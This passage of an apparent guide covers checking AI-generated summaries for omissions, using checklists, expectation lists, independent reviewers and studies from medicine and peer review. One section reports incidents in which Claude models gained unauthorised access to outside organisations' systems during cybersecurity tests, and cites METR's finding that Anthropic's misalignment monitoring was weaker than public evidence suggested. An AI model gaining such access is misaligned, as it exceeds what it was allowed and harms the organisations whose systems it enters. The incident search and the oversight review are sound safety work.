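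The objection is a good reason to reserve the full procedure for outputs whose omissions could do serious harm. It is weaker if people build the list as they work. A nurse who sends off a blood culture could immediately add "result pending" to a discharge list, which takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone reading the whole record a week later. Someone would still need to remove the item if the result arrived before discharge.

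Records of the check can also become too long. AMWA warns that an audit trail detailed enough to be useful may take as long to review as the document itself. For the hospital summary, the five columns are probably enough, and the doctor needs to write comments only for items that aren't clearly present.

### Items that are half-present or appear elsewhere

Suppose a patient needs a kidney blood test within ten days, but the AI summary mentions the test without the deadline. A reviewer limited to "present" or "absent" might mark it "present", and the family doctor might arrange the test for next month. "Partly present" is the right answer, but only if the reviewer also writes down what is missing. Otherwise, reviewers can use it to pass incomplete items. For grade A items, a sensible rule is to treat "partly present" as a failure until someone adds the missing information.

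Many of these cases disappear if the list has one fact per row. "Needs a kidney blood test" and "test due within ten days" can each be present or absent. But splitting every item would make the list much longer, so splitting makes most sense for doses, dates and the names of people who have to do something.

An item may also appear in different words. "Avoid amoxicillin" covers part of a penicillin allergy, because amoxicillin is one kind of penicillin, but it doesn't tell the family doctor to avoid the other kinds or explain why. The reviewer should ask whether the intended reader could act correctly on the output without seeing the record that the reviewer has just read. By that standard, leaving the blood thinner off the discharge medicine list doesn't count as an instruction to stop it, because the family doctor can't tell whether the hospital stopped the drug or the AI omitted it by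 mistake.

Where a fact appears also matters. If a summary mentions a pending culture in the middle of a paragraph about the patient's fifth day, a doctor who reads only the "Follow-up" section will miss it. For the most serious items, the list can specify where the fact must appear. A hospital that counts omissions should count misplaced facts separately from missing ones, because they need different corrections.

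### Sources that are too large or incomplete

Nobody can list everything important in a source of several million pages. The reviewer can instead define the kinds of items that matter and search for every instance. The result then depends on whether the search reaches all the relevant material.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff found that set in August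 2026 while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Although this was a search for incidents rather than a check of an AI-written summary, a reviewer tracing from the first set of transcripts would have considered a report of three incidents complete. People noticed the gap when they collected the material for a different purpose, which suggests that it is worth assembling a large source in a second, independent way.

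A source that is small enough to read can also have gaps. If nobody at the hospital recorded the penicillin allergy, the doctor's list won't include it, and the summary will pass every check without it. The PCAOB requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information they use from a company, or to test the company's controls over that accuracy and completeness. Guidance from the South African institute of accountants (SAICA, 2017) gives separate attention to choosing a suitable source for a completeness test and to the reliability of the population.

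Finding such gaps requires a second source that doesn't depend on the first. When a bank's confirmation letter isn't available, ACCA suggests watching the client log in to online banking, in case there are accounts the auditor didn't know about. A hospital could ask the patient or the pharmacy about allergies and take pending results from the laboratory's own list instead of the ward's notes. Doing this for every item would be slow, so it makes sense to start with the grade A items.

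### Records that the reviewer cannot see

Sometimes the information exists but the reviewer has no access to it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a section on misalignment, the possibility that its models act on goals their developers didn't intend. METR's reviewers read the internal version, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Someone with only the public version could have checked every sentence without learning this.

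The reviewers' access was limited too. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they could see what the public version lacked, but couldn't check the internal report against Anthropic's underlying records to find what it had left out.

METR had more access when it later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its readers had less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they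 know that it exists and that the conclusions depend on it.

If the ward doctor can't open the records of a specialist clinic that treated the patient, the expectation list should still have a row for the clinic's advice, marked "not checked", with the reason. If the row is missing or blank, the next person may assume the clinic gave no advice.

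## Writing checklists that find omissions

A hospital that doesn't have time to list the important facts for each patient can write one list, a *standing checklist*, and use it for every discharge summary. An expectation list, by contrast, comes from a single source. After reading one patient's discharge orders, the ward doctor can write "Stop the blood thinner". A standing checklist can only include a general item such as "Each drug that the hospital started, stopped or changed", so the reviewer still has to open the record to find out which drugs those are.

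With a standing checklist, reviewers therefore don't have to decide what matters each time, but they still have to read the source. The hospital can also improve the checklist as it finds mistakes. If staff discover that summaries have been leaving out pending test results, they can add an item so that reviewers check for them in every later summary. The main disadvantage is that somebody has to foresee what will be left out.

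### Starting from what the AI tends to leave out

The best guide to future omissions is a record of past ones, and some of that record is public for AI scribes. For *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) had actors perform eight medical consultations, ran the recordings through seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, with a median of one to six per consultation depending on the product. The scribes most often left out psychosocial context (such as stress at work or a fear of dementia), normal findings, and symptoms that patients reported.

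Reviewers could easily overlook all of these. For example, a normal finding hardly seems worth recording, but if a normal heart exam is left out of the note, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone listened to the patient's heart.

A checklist based only on frequency would fill up with minor items. Four doctors rated the severity of each error, and only 5.3% of omissions scored 4 or more out of 5, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so numerous that they still made up 60% of errors at that level. The checklist should include details the AI often omits, as well as those it rarely omits but whose omission could do serious harm, such as allergies.

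The products that Draper and colleagues tested from August 2024 to January 2025 have probably changed since, and consultation notes differ from hospital summaries. An organisation should therefore compare a sample of its own outputs with their sources before it writes the checklist. A sample of 30 outputs has a 96% chance of including at least one example of an omission that affects one in ten outputs, but only a 45% chance if the omission affects one in fifty. People who know the field will have to draw on experience to write most of the checklist items for rare, dangerous omissions.

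The sample should include difficult cases. In the scribe tests, notes of a rash consultation with an uncertain diagnosis had a median of five errors, while notes of a headache consultation with a clear diagnosis and plan had a median of zero. Longer notes did not have noticeably fewer errors.

### Making each item concrete

Suppose a patient with headaches mentions that they began soon after a cousin was diagnosed with a brain tumour, and the AI scribe leaves this out of the note. If the checklist has an item called "Social history", the reviewer will find "lives with partner, non-smoker" and mark the item present. An item called "What the patient fears the symptoms might mean" would reveal the omission.

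The same change improves other items:

| Vague item | Concrete item |
|---|---|
| Social history | Any worry, or any pressure at work or home, that the patient connected with the symptoms |
| Examination | Each normal finding that made a serious cause less likely |
| Symptoms | When each symptom began, how often it occurs and what makes it worse |
| Medicines | Each drug the patient takes, with its dose and any side effect the patient reported |

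Software engineers have had a similar difficulty. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta object that reviewers who use checklists must rely on unsystematic techniques, much like reviewers with no method. They propose giving each reviewer a systematic way to search for one class of fault. For hospital summaries, one person could trace every drug from the chart to the summary while another traces every test and appointment.

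A standing item also needs a possible answer that an item drawn from a particular source doesn't, which is "not in source". The ward doctor who lists "Allergic to penicillin" already knows that the allergy exists, so "absent" can only mean that the summary lacks it. But if a reviewer marks "side effects" absent in a consultation note, the scribe may have omitted them or the patient may have had none. The reviewer should first look in the source and write down where the information is, or "not in source", before looking for it in the output and writing down its place there.

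### What people fail to notice about an incomplete list

Even a careful author will leave something off the checklist, and the people using it are unlikely to notice. The classic evidence is a 1978 experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein reported in *Fault Trees* (reprinted in 2012). The experiment used a *fault tree* for a car that wouldn't start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches and then into more specific causes.

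One group of students saw the full tree, which had six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the main branches removed. Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start and estimated how many of the delays each branch accounted for. If people noticed what was missing, they would move its whole share into "all other problems". The researchers published the results in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980):

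| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First shortened tree (29 people) | Second shortened tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
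| Correct share for "all other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the first shortened tree, the missing branches had accounted for 39% of failures, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6 percentage points. People gave most of the missing share to the causes they could still see, raising the battery's share, for example, from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues also tested professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 13 who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%, and the 16 who saw the first shortened tree gave it 21.5%, when the correct share was 44.1%. The researchers considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. But the groups were small, and even the mechanics left out more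 than half of the missing share.

A second study by the same researchers replicated the result and found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) describes the same underestimation of "all other" causes and tests three possible explanations: availability (causes come to mind less easily when they aren't in view), credibility (how far people trust the source of the tree), and ambiguity. The first two could easily affect a checklist, because reviewers may not think of what it lacks and may assume that whoever wrote it included everything important.

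These experiments measured estimates of causes, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) provided more direct evidence in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* by testing an incomplete checklist in use. Ninety medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students had a list of 17 possible diagnoses and knew that the correct one might be missing, as it was in half of their cases.

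Students without a list made the correct diagnosis 49% of the time. With a list, they were right in 75% of cases when it included the correct diagnosis and 43% when it didn't. The drop from 49% to 43% was not statistically significant, so the incomplete list may not have reduced accuracy. But both kinds of list raised students' confidence by almost the same amount, about 10 points on a scale from 10 to 100. If a hospital adopts a checklist with no item for pending results, reviewers might still miss them and be more confident than before that their review was complete.

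### Adding an "anything else" item

Ending the checklist with "Is anything else missing?" probably isn't enough. The fault tree had a similar branch, "all other problems," and people gave it far too little weight even though they were told that the other categories probably didn't cover everything.

Kämmer and colleagues tested a general prompt more directly. Another group of students had no list but had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered before choosing one. They were right 53% of the time, not significantly better than the 49% for students who only gave a final answer. They wrote down an average of about four diagnoses per case, roughly as many as the students who had a list of 17.

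An "anything else" item takes little time, so it is still worth including, but nobody should count on it to make up for a poor checklist. It would probably work better if it required a specific answer, such as the most important fact in the record that no other item covers and where that fact appears in the summary. Reviewers would then have to search outside the checklist at least once, though neither experiment tested this version.

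### Evidence from peer review

Scientific journals have a problem much like the hospital's. A report of a clinical trial can read well and still omit how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, or what harms occurred. CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, lists what such reports must contain. Two groups of researchers have tested ways of getting peer reviewers to check for these items, with very different results.

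Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After a short online course, each checked one manuscript with an online tool. The tool split eight important parts of CONSORT into specific points, and the reviewer had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the manuscript fully reported each point. A single "no" marked the whole part as incomplete. Pairs of experienced researchers assessed the same manuscripts to establish the correct answers.

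The novices caught 86% of the incomplete parts, while the journals' ordinary peer reviewers had caught 20%. These figures measure how many omissions people caught, so they are more relevant than most of the evidence on checklists. But the comparison favours the tool, because the ordinary reviewers were judging whole manuscripts and had not been given this specific task. It shows how much people miss when they read without specific questions, but is much weaker evidence on whether this tool is better than another set of questions.

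The novices also wrongly flagged 39% of the complete parts, compared with 23% for the ordinary reviewers. Some of these false alarms may come from the tool's strict rule, since the experienced researchers counted only gaps that would really hinder someone using the trial's results. Even so, at 39% per part, a manuscript with all eight parts complete would get about three false flags on average. If the mistakes were independent, only about 2% of complete manuscripts would get none. At a similar rate, hospital reviewers would query nearly every complete summary, and they might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

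The novices did worse on a ninth check, which required comparing the manuscript with another document. Researchers are supposed to register a trial's main outcome publicly, and the novices checked whether the manuscript had added, dropped or changed it. They caught 61% of these switches, while ordinary reviewers caught 11%. The 61% is uncertain because there were few switches, and switches include changes as well as omissions. But a reviewer of an AI summary also has to compare two documents, so 61% may be a better guide than 86% to what a checklist can achieve there.

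#### Sending reviewers a reminder

The second intervention was much lighter. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials with medical journals, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. In one, some reviewers received an extra email that listed ten important CONSORT items, briefly described each, and asked them to check for the items and have authors add any that were missing. The other did the same for trial protocols, using a guideline called SPIRIT.

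The emailed reminders made no clear difference. In 243 published trial reports, an average of 69.3% of the ten items were adequately reported when reviewers got the reminder, compared with 66.6% when they didn't. In 178 published protocols, the averages were 46.1% and 45.6%.

The results probably differ partly because some people had to answer every checklist item while others only received the checklist. But the studies also measured different things. Chauvin and colleagues counted what reviewers detected, whereas Speich and colleagues looked at the final articles. A reviewer in the email trials might have found a gap without reporting it, or the authors might have ignored the request to fix it. Both possibilities are good reasons for a hospital to require a written answer for each item and to hold the summary until somebody has corrected the gaps.

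### Results from medicine, and the lack of tests on AI output

Checklists are best known from surgery, where the evidence is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites work by Haynes in which complications and in-hospital deaths fell after a surgical safety checklist was introduced. But researchers led by David Urbach found no significant fall in either when hospitals in Ontario introduced such checklists. Surgical teams use these lists to make sure they carry out certain steps, so neither result shows whether a checklist helps someone find a gap in a document.

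Diagnostic checklists also have a mixed record, though the studies cover errors in general rather than omissions alone. According to *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, clinicians made fewer errors in reading heart tracings and diagnosing valve disease when they used a checklist to verify their conclusions. But *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, includes a study in which a checklist of symptoms did no better than usual care. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainees with lists of possible diagnoses did not make significantly fewer errors than trainees without them.

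No experiment yet seems to have given people a checklist for reviewing AI output and counted the omissions they found. Evaluations of AI summaries often cover only unreviewed drafts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, for example, reports that 6.8% of an AI system's summaries at a Dutch hospital scored low for completeness, because of omissions rather than invented content. The researchers deliberately rated the summaries before any clinician edited them, and left the effects of editing to a later study.

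The trial by Chauvin and colleagues is therefore the best available evidence, and it supports using a checklist of specific points that a trained reviewer must answer one by one.

### Ticking without looking

Suppose a checklist has 12 items, and the AI omits each of them from 3% of summaries. A reviewer who ticks every box without opening the record will be correct on 97% of the items. But if the omissions are independent, about 31% of the summaries will lack at least one item, and the reviewer will miss all of these. Because the ticks are nearly always correct, the reviewer may never see a sign of a problem.

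Requiring reviewers to record where each item appears, as with an expectation list, makes this harder and lets a colleague check the answer in a few seconds. But general locations are easy to guess, because almost every summary mentions drugs under "Medicines". For the most serious items, the reviewer could copy out the few words that contain the information. If an item covers a test and its deadline, a reviewer who copies "kidney blood test" has a good chance of noticing that the deadline is missing.

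People can also fill in a location column badly. Authors who submit a trial protocol to a journal often include a completed SPIRIT checklist, which gives the page where each item appears. *The SPIRIT Checklist*, an editorial by editors who handle these protocols, lists "pet peeves" that include items left blank or marked "N/A" without a reason, and checklists that cite page numbers when the protocol has none. The editors also report that specialist SPIRIT reviewers often find problems that other peer reviewers haven't mentioned. A completed checklist is therefore weak evidence that an item is present unless someone looks for it in the protocol.

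A "not applicable" option needs particular care because it lets a reviewer skip an item without searching. For a hospital summary, "no pending results" should count as an answer only if the reviewer records where and when they looked, such as the laboratory's list at 2 p.m. on the day of discharge. A form with blank items should not count as complete.

It also helps to keep the checklist short and to have someone other than the reviewer look up a few of the answers each week. Software that fills in the locations would save time, but the reviewer could then approve them as carelessly as they might tick a box. None of the trials compared ticks with locations, so this advice rests on reasoning and the editors' experience.

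### Revising the checklist from logged misses

Somebody has to keep a log of the omissions that get through review. Its most useful column records whether the checklist already had an item for the missing fact. Suppose a hospital finds 20 omissions in summaries that its reviewers approved, some from family doctors' complaints and the rest by comparing a sample with the records. The checklist had no suitable item for 12 of them. For the other 8, it had an item, but the reviewer marked the missing fact as present.

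The hospital can add items for the 12, starting with those that could do the most harm. New items won't help with the other 8. If 5 of those involved "Follow-up arranged", reviewers may have accepted any mention of an appointment, even without a date. Splitting the item into the appointment, its date and the person responsible for booking it would make that mistake less likely. If the items for the remaining 3 were clearly worded, the hospital should look at how reviewers fill in the form.

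Family doctors can only complain about omissions they notice, so the log also needs the sample. Otherwise, the checklist will fill with gaps that annoy people, while a missing allergy stays out of the log until a patient has a reaction.

Items should also come off the list, since each one takes time and produces false alarms. If a careful comparison of 300 summaries with their records finds none that omits a particular item, the true omission rate is probably below 1%, and the hospital can drop the item unless omitting it from a summary would be dangerous. The hospital shouldn't base this decision on the reviewers' own forms, because a row with no recorded omissions could mean that the AI always includes the information or that reviewers have stopped looking for it.

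A checklist needs an owner who has regular time to update it. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which covers safety checklists, emphasises that successful checklists need strong organisational support. Updates also need to happen fairly often. According to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, CONSORT first appeared in 1996 and was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. That may be often enough for trial reports, but an AI supplier can change the model behind a product at any time. After such a change, the hospital should compare a new sample of summaries with their records, because the new version may omit different things, including some that nobody has thought to put on the checklist.

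## Judging before seeing the output, and using a second reviewer

Even with a good checklist, reviewers may search a summary less carefully if it reads convincingly or if they know a colleague has already approved it. They might catch more if they commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's output, or if a second reviewer works without seeing the first one's results. Researchers have tested both approaches, but mostly on errors in general rather than omissions.

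### Answering before the AI does

Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing. Later research on it often cites an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the questions, the researchers made it fail to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and so leave it off the list.

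On those questions, people without AI picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. When the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, people did so only 8% of the time, even though they could see the photograph. Cognitive forcing raised the figure to 27%, reversing a little under half of the drop caused by the faulty advice.

The 27% from Buçinca and colleagues combines three designs, so it doesn't measure the effect of judging first on its own. People either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The three designs did not differ significantly. The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically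 significant.

Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in AI conversations, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

### Forty heart sounds

The most direct recent test is by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Half the participants saw the advice before they heard each sound. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and gave a final answer.

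The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had scripted its advice to get worse. The advice was correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture shown with each sound came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The answers people gave before seeing the advice were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the sounds had not become harder. In the last block, those who judged first got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

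Since the AI was wrong about every sound in that block, these figures are also the shares of its advice that people rejected. The group that first judged each sound for itself still gave the AI's answer in the end on nearly half of them. Some of those wrong answers were people's own mistakes, but the group's final answers were worse than its unaided ones, so people must have given up correct answers.

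Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell during the experiment before their trust in the system did, although the accuracy of those answers didn't fall. A doctor who keeps disagreeing with a system described as 96% accurate can conclude either that the system is failing or that they are bad at interpreting heart sounds. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

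The researchers call this explanation tentative, but *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) gives it some support. The study analysed what 80 physicians said as they diagnosed cases with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When physicians made wrong decisions, it was often because they had poorly monitored their own reasoning as well as the AI.

The result is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. The two groups' accuracy changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks. But each group had only 24 people, and individuals differed widely, so the 13-point gap in the last block could easily have been much smaller in another sample. A system that goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is also unusual. For a reviewer of AI text, the bigger limitation is that participants answered a yes-or-no question about each sound and never had to find something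 missing from a document.

### Whether the person or the AI should go first

Other studies disagree on whether it helps to judge before seeing the output. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises several in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had made a provisional decision first, and another that found no significant difference in accuracy.

One experiment is closer to a search for omissions because its participants worked through a list. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to mark each of 33 named findings as present or absent. An AI tool did the same. Eleven radiologists saw its answers together with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. A panel of 10 to 13 other radiologists provided the correct answers.

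| | Saw the AI's answers at once | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding present when the AI had flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Missed a finding that was present | 16% | 17% |
| Marked a finding that was absent | 8% | 9% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |

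The last two rows cover only findings that radiologists tend to agree about. They suggest that judging first protects people a little from bad advice but also makes them benefit a little less from good advice. The differences are small given how few participants there were, and the overall share of missed findings was practically the same.

Radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate. In 47 of the 70 changes, the radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged. The form may have contributed to the misses, because every finding was set to "no" by default, so a radiologist could record a finding as absent without looking for it. This is a good reason to leave each row of an omission check blank until the reviewer fills it in.

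These radiologists were too reluctant to change their answers, whereas the participants in the heart-sound experiment were too willing. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced specialists in rehabilitation medicine, offers a possible reason for the radiologists' reluctance. When advice comes after doctors have made their own judgement, any contradiction is more obvious and can feel like a threat to their professional identity, particularly for senior experts. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their everyday work. Many of the people classifying heart sounds were students or junior doctors, and they had just heard how accurate the AI was.

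The way the AI presents a disagreement may also matter. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested 70 clinicians on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Whether the clinician or the AI answered first, the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. Clinicians who answered first often revised their work after this comparison. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

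Even so, judging first was no better overall. Clinicians scored 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's answers and 85% when they answered after, which was not a significant difference. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's answers first did significantly better, by about 9 percentage points. But the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was usually a good idea. Judging first mainly protects against wrong AI answers, so it had little chance to help in a trial where the AI was mostly correct.

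#### How much evidence people ask for

AI recommendations can also change how people decide without significantly changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some people had no AI, some received an AI recommendation, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools that gave no recommendation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present.

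An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose ten themes are present and ten are absent. One person accepts 6 of the real themes and 2 of the false ones, and another accepts 8 of the real ones and 4 of the false ones. Both are right 14 times out of 20. Under signal detection theory, the method Benk and Miller used, they would have the same *sensitivity*, the ability to tell real themes from false ones. But their *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes, would be 0.29 for the first person and −0.29 for the second.

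If the same shift occurs when people check a summary, the second reviewer would mark twice as many missing items "present" as the first, though this is an extrapolation from word puzzles. In the experiment, people who received a recommendation lowered their criterion even when they also had tools for exploring alternatives. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on their criterion. Keeping the AI's conclusion out of sight may therefore work better than showing it to an expert along with a warning.

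### Committing to a list instead of a verdict

Whether the disappointing results apply to omissions depends on what the reviewer commits to before seeing the output. Reviewers can't judge whether a summary is complete before they see it, so they have to write down something else first. The obvious choice is a list of what they expect the summary to include.

A reviewer can easily abandon a verdict when the AI disagrees. Someone who thought a heart sound was normal, then learns that the AI classified it as abnormal, can only listen again and wonder which is right. A ward doctor who has written down "Allergic to penicillin" and its location in the record has something firmer to check. If the summary omits the allergy, the doctor can reopen the entry and confirm that it should be included. Self-doubt has less influence here because the doctor only needs to see whether the allergy is in the record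 and the summary.

Sticking to a first judgment would also do less damage for the ward doctor. The radiologists did worse when they kept their own answers after the AI had found something they had missed. The ward doctor should stick to the list and keep looking for the allergy, however well the summary reads. If the summary includes something important that the list lacks, the doctor loses nothing, because the family doctor will still see it in the summary.

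This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared people who had committed to a verdict with people who had written a list. The X-ray experiment shows that a list of names won't make people notice everything. Radiologists with 33 named findings in front of them missed about one in six, whether or not they judged first. Both groups had the same list, so the experiment tested when people should see the AI's answers, not whether a list helps.

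Reviewers could still doubt their own lists after seeing the output. Suppose the doctor listed the physiotherapist's advice about stairs, but the AI left it out. The doctor might decide that the AI knows what a family doctor needs and cross the advice off the list instead of adding it to the output. A simple precaution is to let reviewers add items to their lists after they open the output, but require a written reason for removing one.

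The same approach works for an analysis. Suppose an AI system is about to report on whether a company should renew a supplier's contract. Before reading the report, a reviewer can list what it should cover, such as the notice period, the price rise in year two and the three late deliveries in March. The reviewer can then look for each item, and a report that doesn't mention the late deliveries is incomplete whatever it recommends. If the reviewer wrote only "renew", they would have no list to check against, and a persuasive report could change their mind.

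### Two people extracting the same data

A list made in advance won't include what its author overlooked, so a second person may still be necessary. The best evidence on this comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers combine the results of many studies. They copy data from each study's report into a standard form, a step called *data extraction*. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that about 30% of items differ from the correct data when one person extracts them. It counts both omitted and wrongly recorded information as errors.

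A second person can check the first person's completed form, much as a human reviewer checks an AI draft, or both can fill in a form independently and then settle their differences, a method called *double extraction*. In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues compared the two methods in a pilot study using 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. For each trial, one pair of reviewers extracted the data independently of each other, while in another pair one person extracted the data and the other checked it. The researchers then compared each pair's agreed data with a reference set.

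Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, report the results, which Buscemi and colleagues published in 2006. Extraction by one person with a check by another produced 21.7% more errors in relative terms than double extraction. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. But for omissions alone, the difference was only 6.6%, and it was not statistically significant. Mathes and colleagues attribute most of the overall advantage to fewer inaccuracies. (Their table and text disagree about which type of error one of the p-values belongs to, so the significance of the separate results is a little uncertain.)

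This result weakens the case for using a second independent reader to find omissions. Checking a finished form resembles vouching and extracting from the source resembles tracing, so independent extraction should have caught many more of them. One possible explanation is that the form reveals many omissions. If a trial's dropout rate is missing, the checker sees an empty box and looks for the number. A hospital summary written in prose has no empty boxes, so a second independent reader could help more there. The study was also small, so it may have missed a real difference.

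Choosing a more experienced second person may not help much either. Mathes and colleagues describe a comparison of people with minimal, moderate and substantial experience of this work. All three groups omitted roughly 10% to 14% of items, with no significant differences. Knowledge of the subject, as distinct from experience with the procedure, did seem to help in several of the studies of AI output.

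Mathes and colleagues searched for comparisons of this kind up to the end of 2016 and found only the one by Buscemi and colleagues. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a later randomised trial in which 100 graduate students extracted data from trials and then cross-checked one another's work. Mathes and colleagues suggest saving double extraction for the data on which a review's conclusions depend. For the hospital summary, that would mean asking a second person to list only the grade A facts.

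### Using an AI system as one of the two

A second person is expensive, so researchers have started to test AI systems in that role, using two quite different arrangements. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, versions of Claude that are now several generations old extracted the data for six systematic reviews, and a person checked the result. The researchers compared this with extraction by people alone. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and Elicit, a research tool, could replace one of two human extractors. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* is a published protocol for a randomised trial.

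For finding omissions, how the person and the AI work together matters more than which AI system is used. A person who only checks what the AI extracted is mostly confirming what it found, but if the person and the AI each make a list from the source, either can include something the other missed.

The AI's list is independent only if the AI can't see the person's. In the trial with written cases, Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently, but when the clinician went first, the system received the clinician's answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the AI did. Recommended next steps also overlapped more, at 52% compared with 24%. The analysis was small and not planned in advance, but the difference is large.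 An AI system that has seen a doctor's list may copy from it, and the doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation.

A hospital could combine both kinds of independence in four steps:

1. A person goes through the source and makes an expectation list before seeing anything from an AI.
2. An AI system makes its own list from the same source, without access to the person's list or to the output under review.
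3. Someone matches the two lists item by item and marks which items appear on both and which on only one.
4. A second person settles the differences by looking in the source, and the reviewer traces the combined list into the output.

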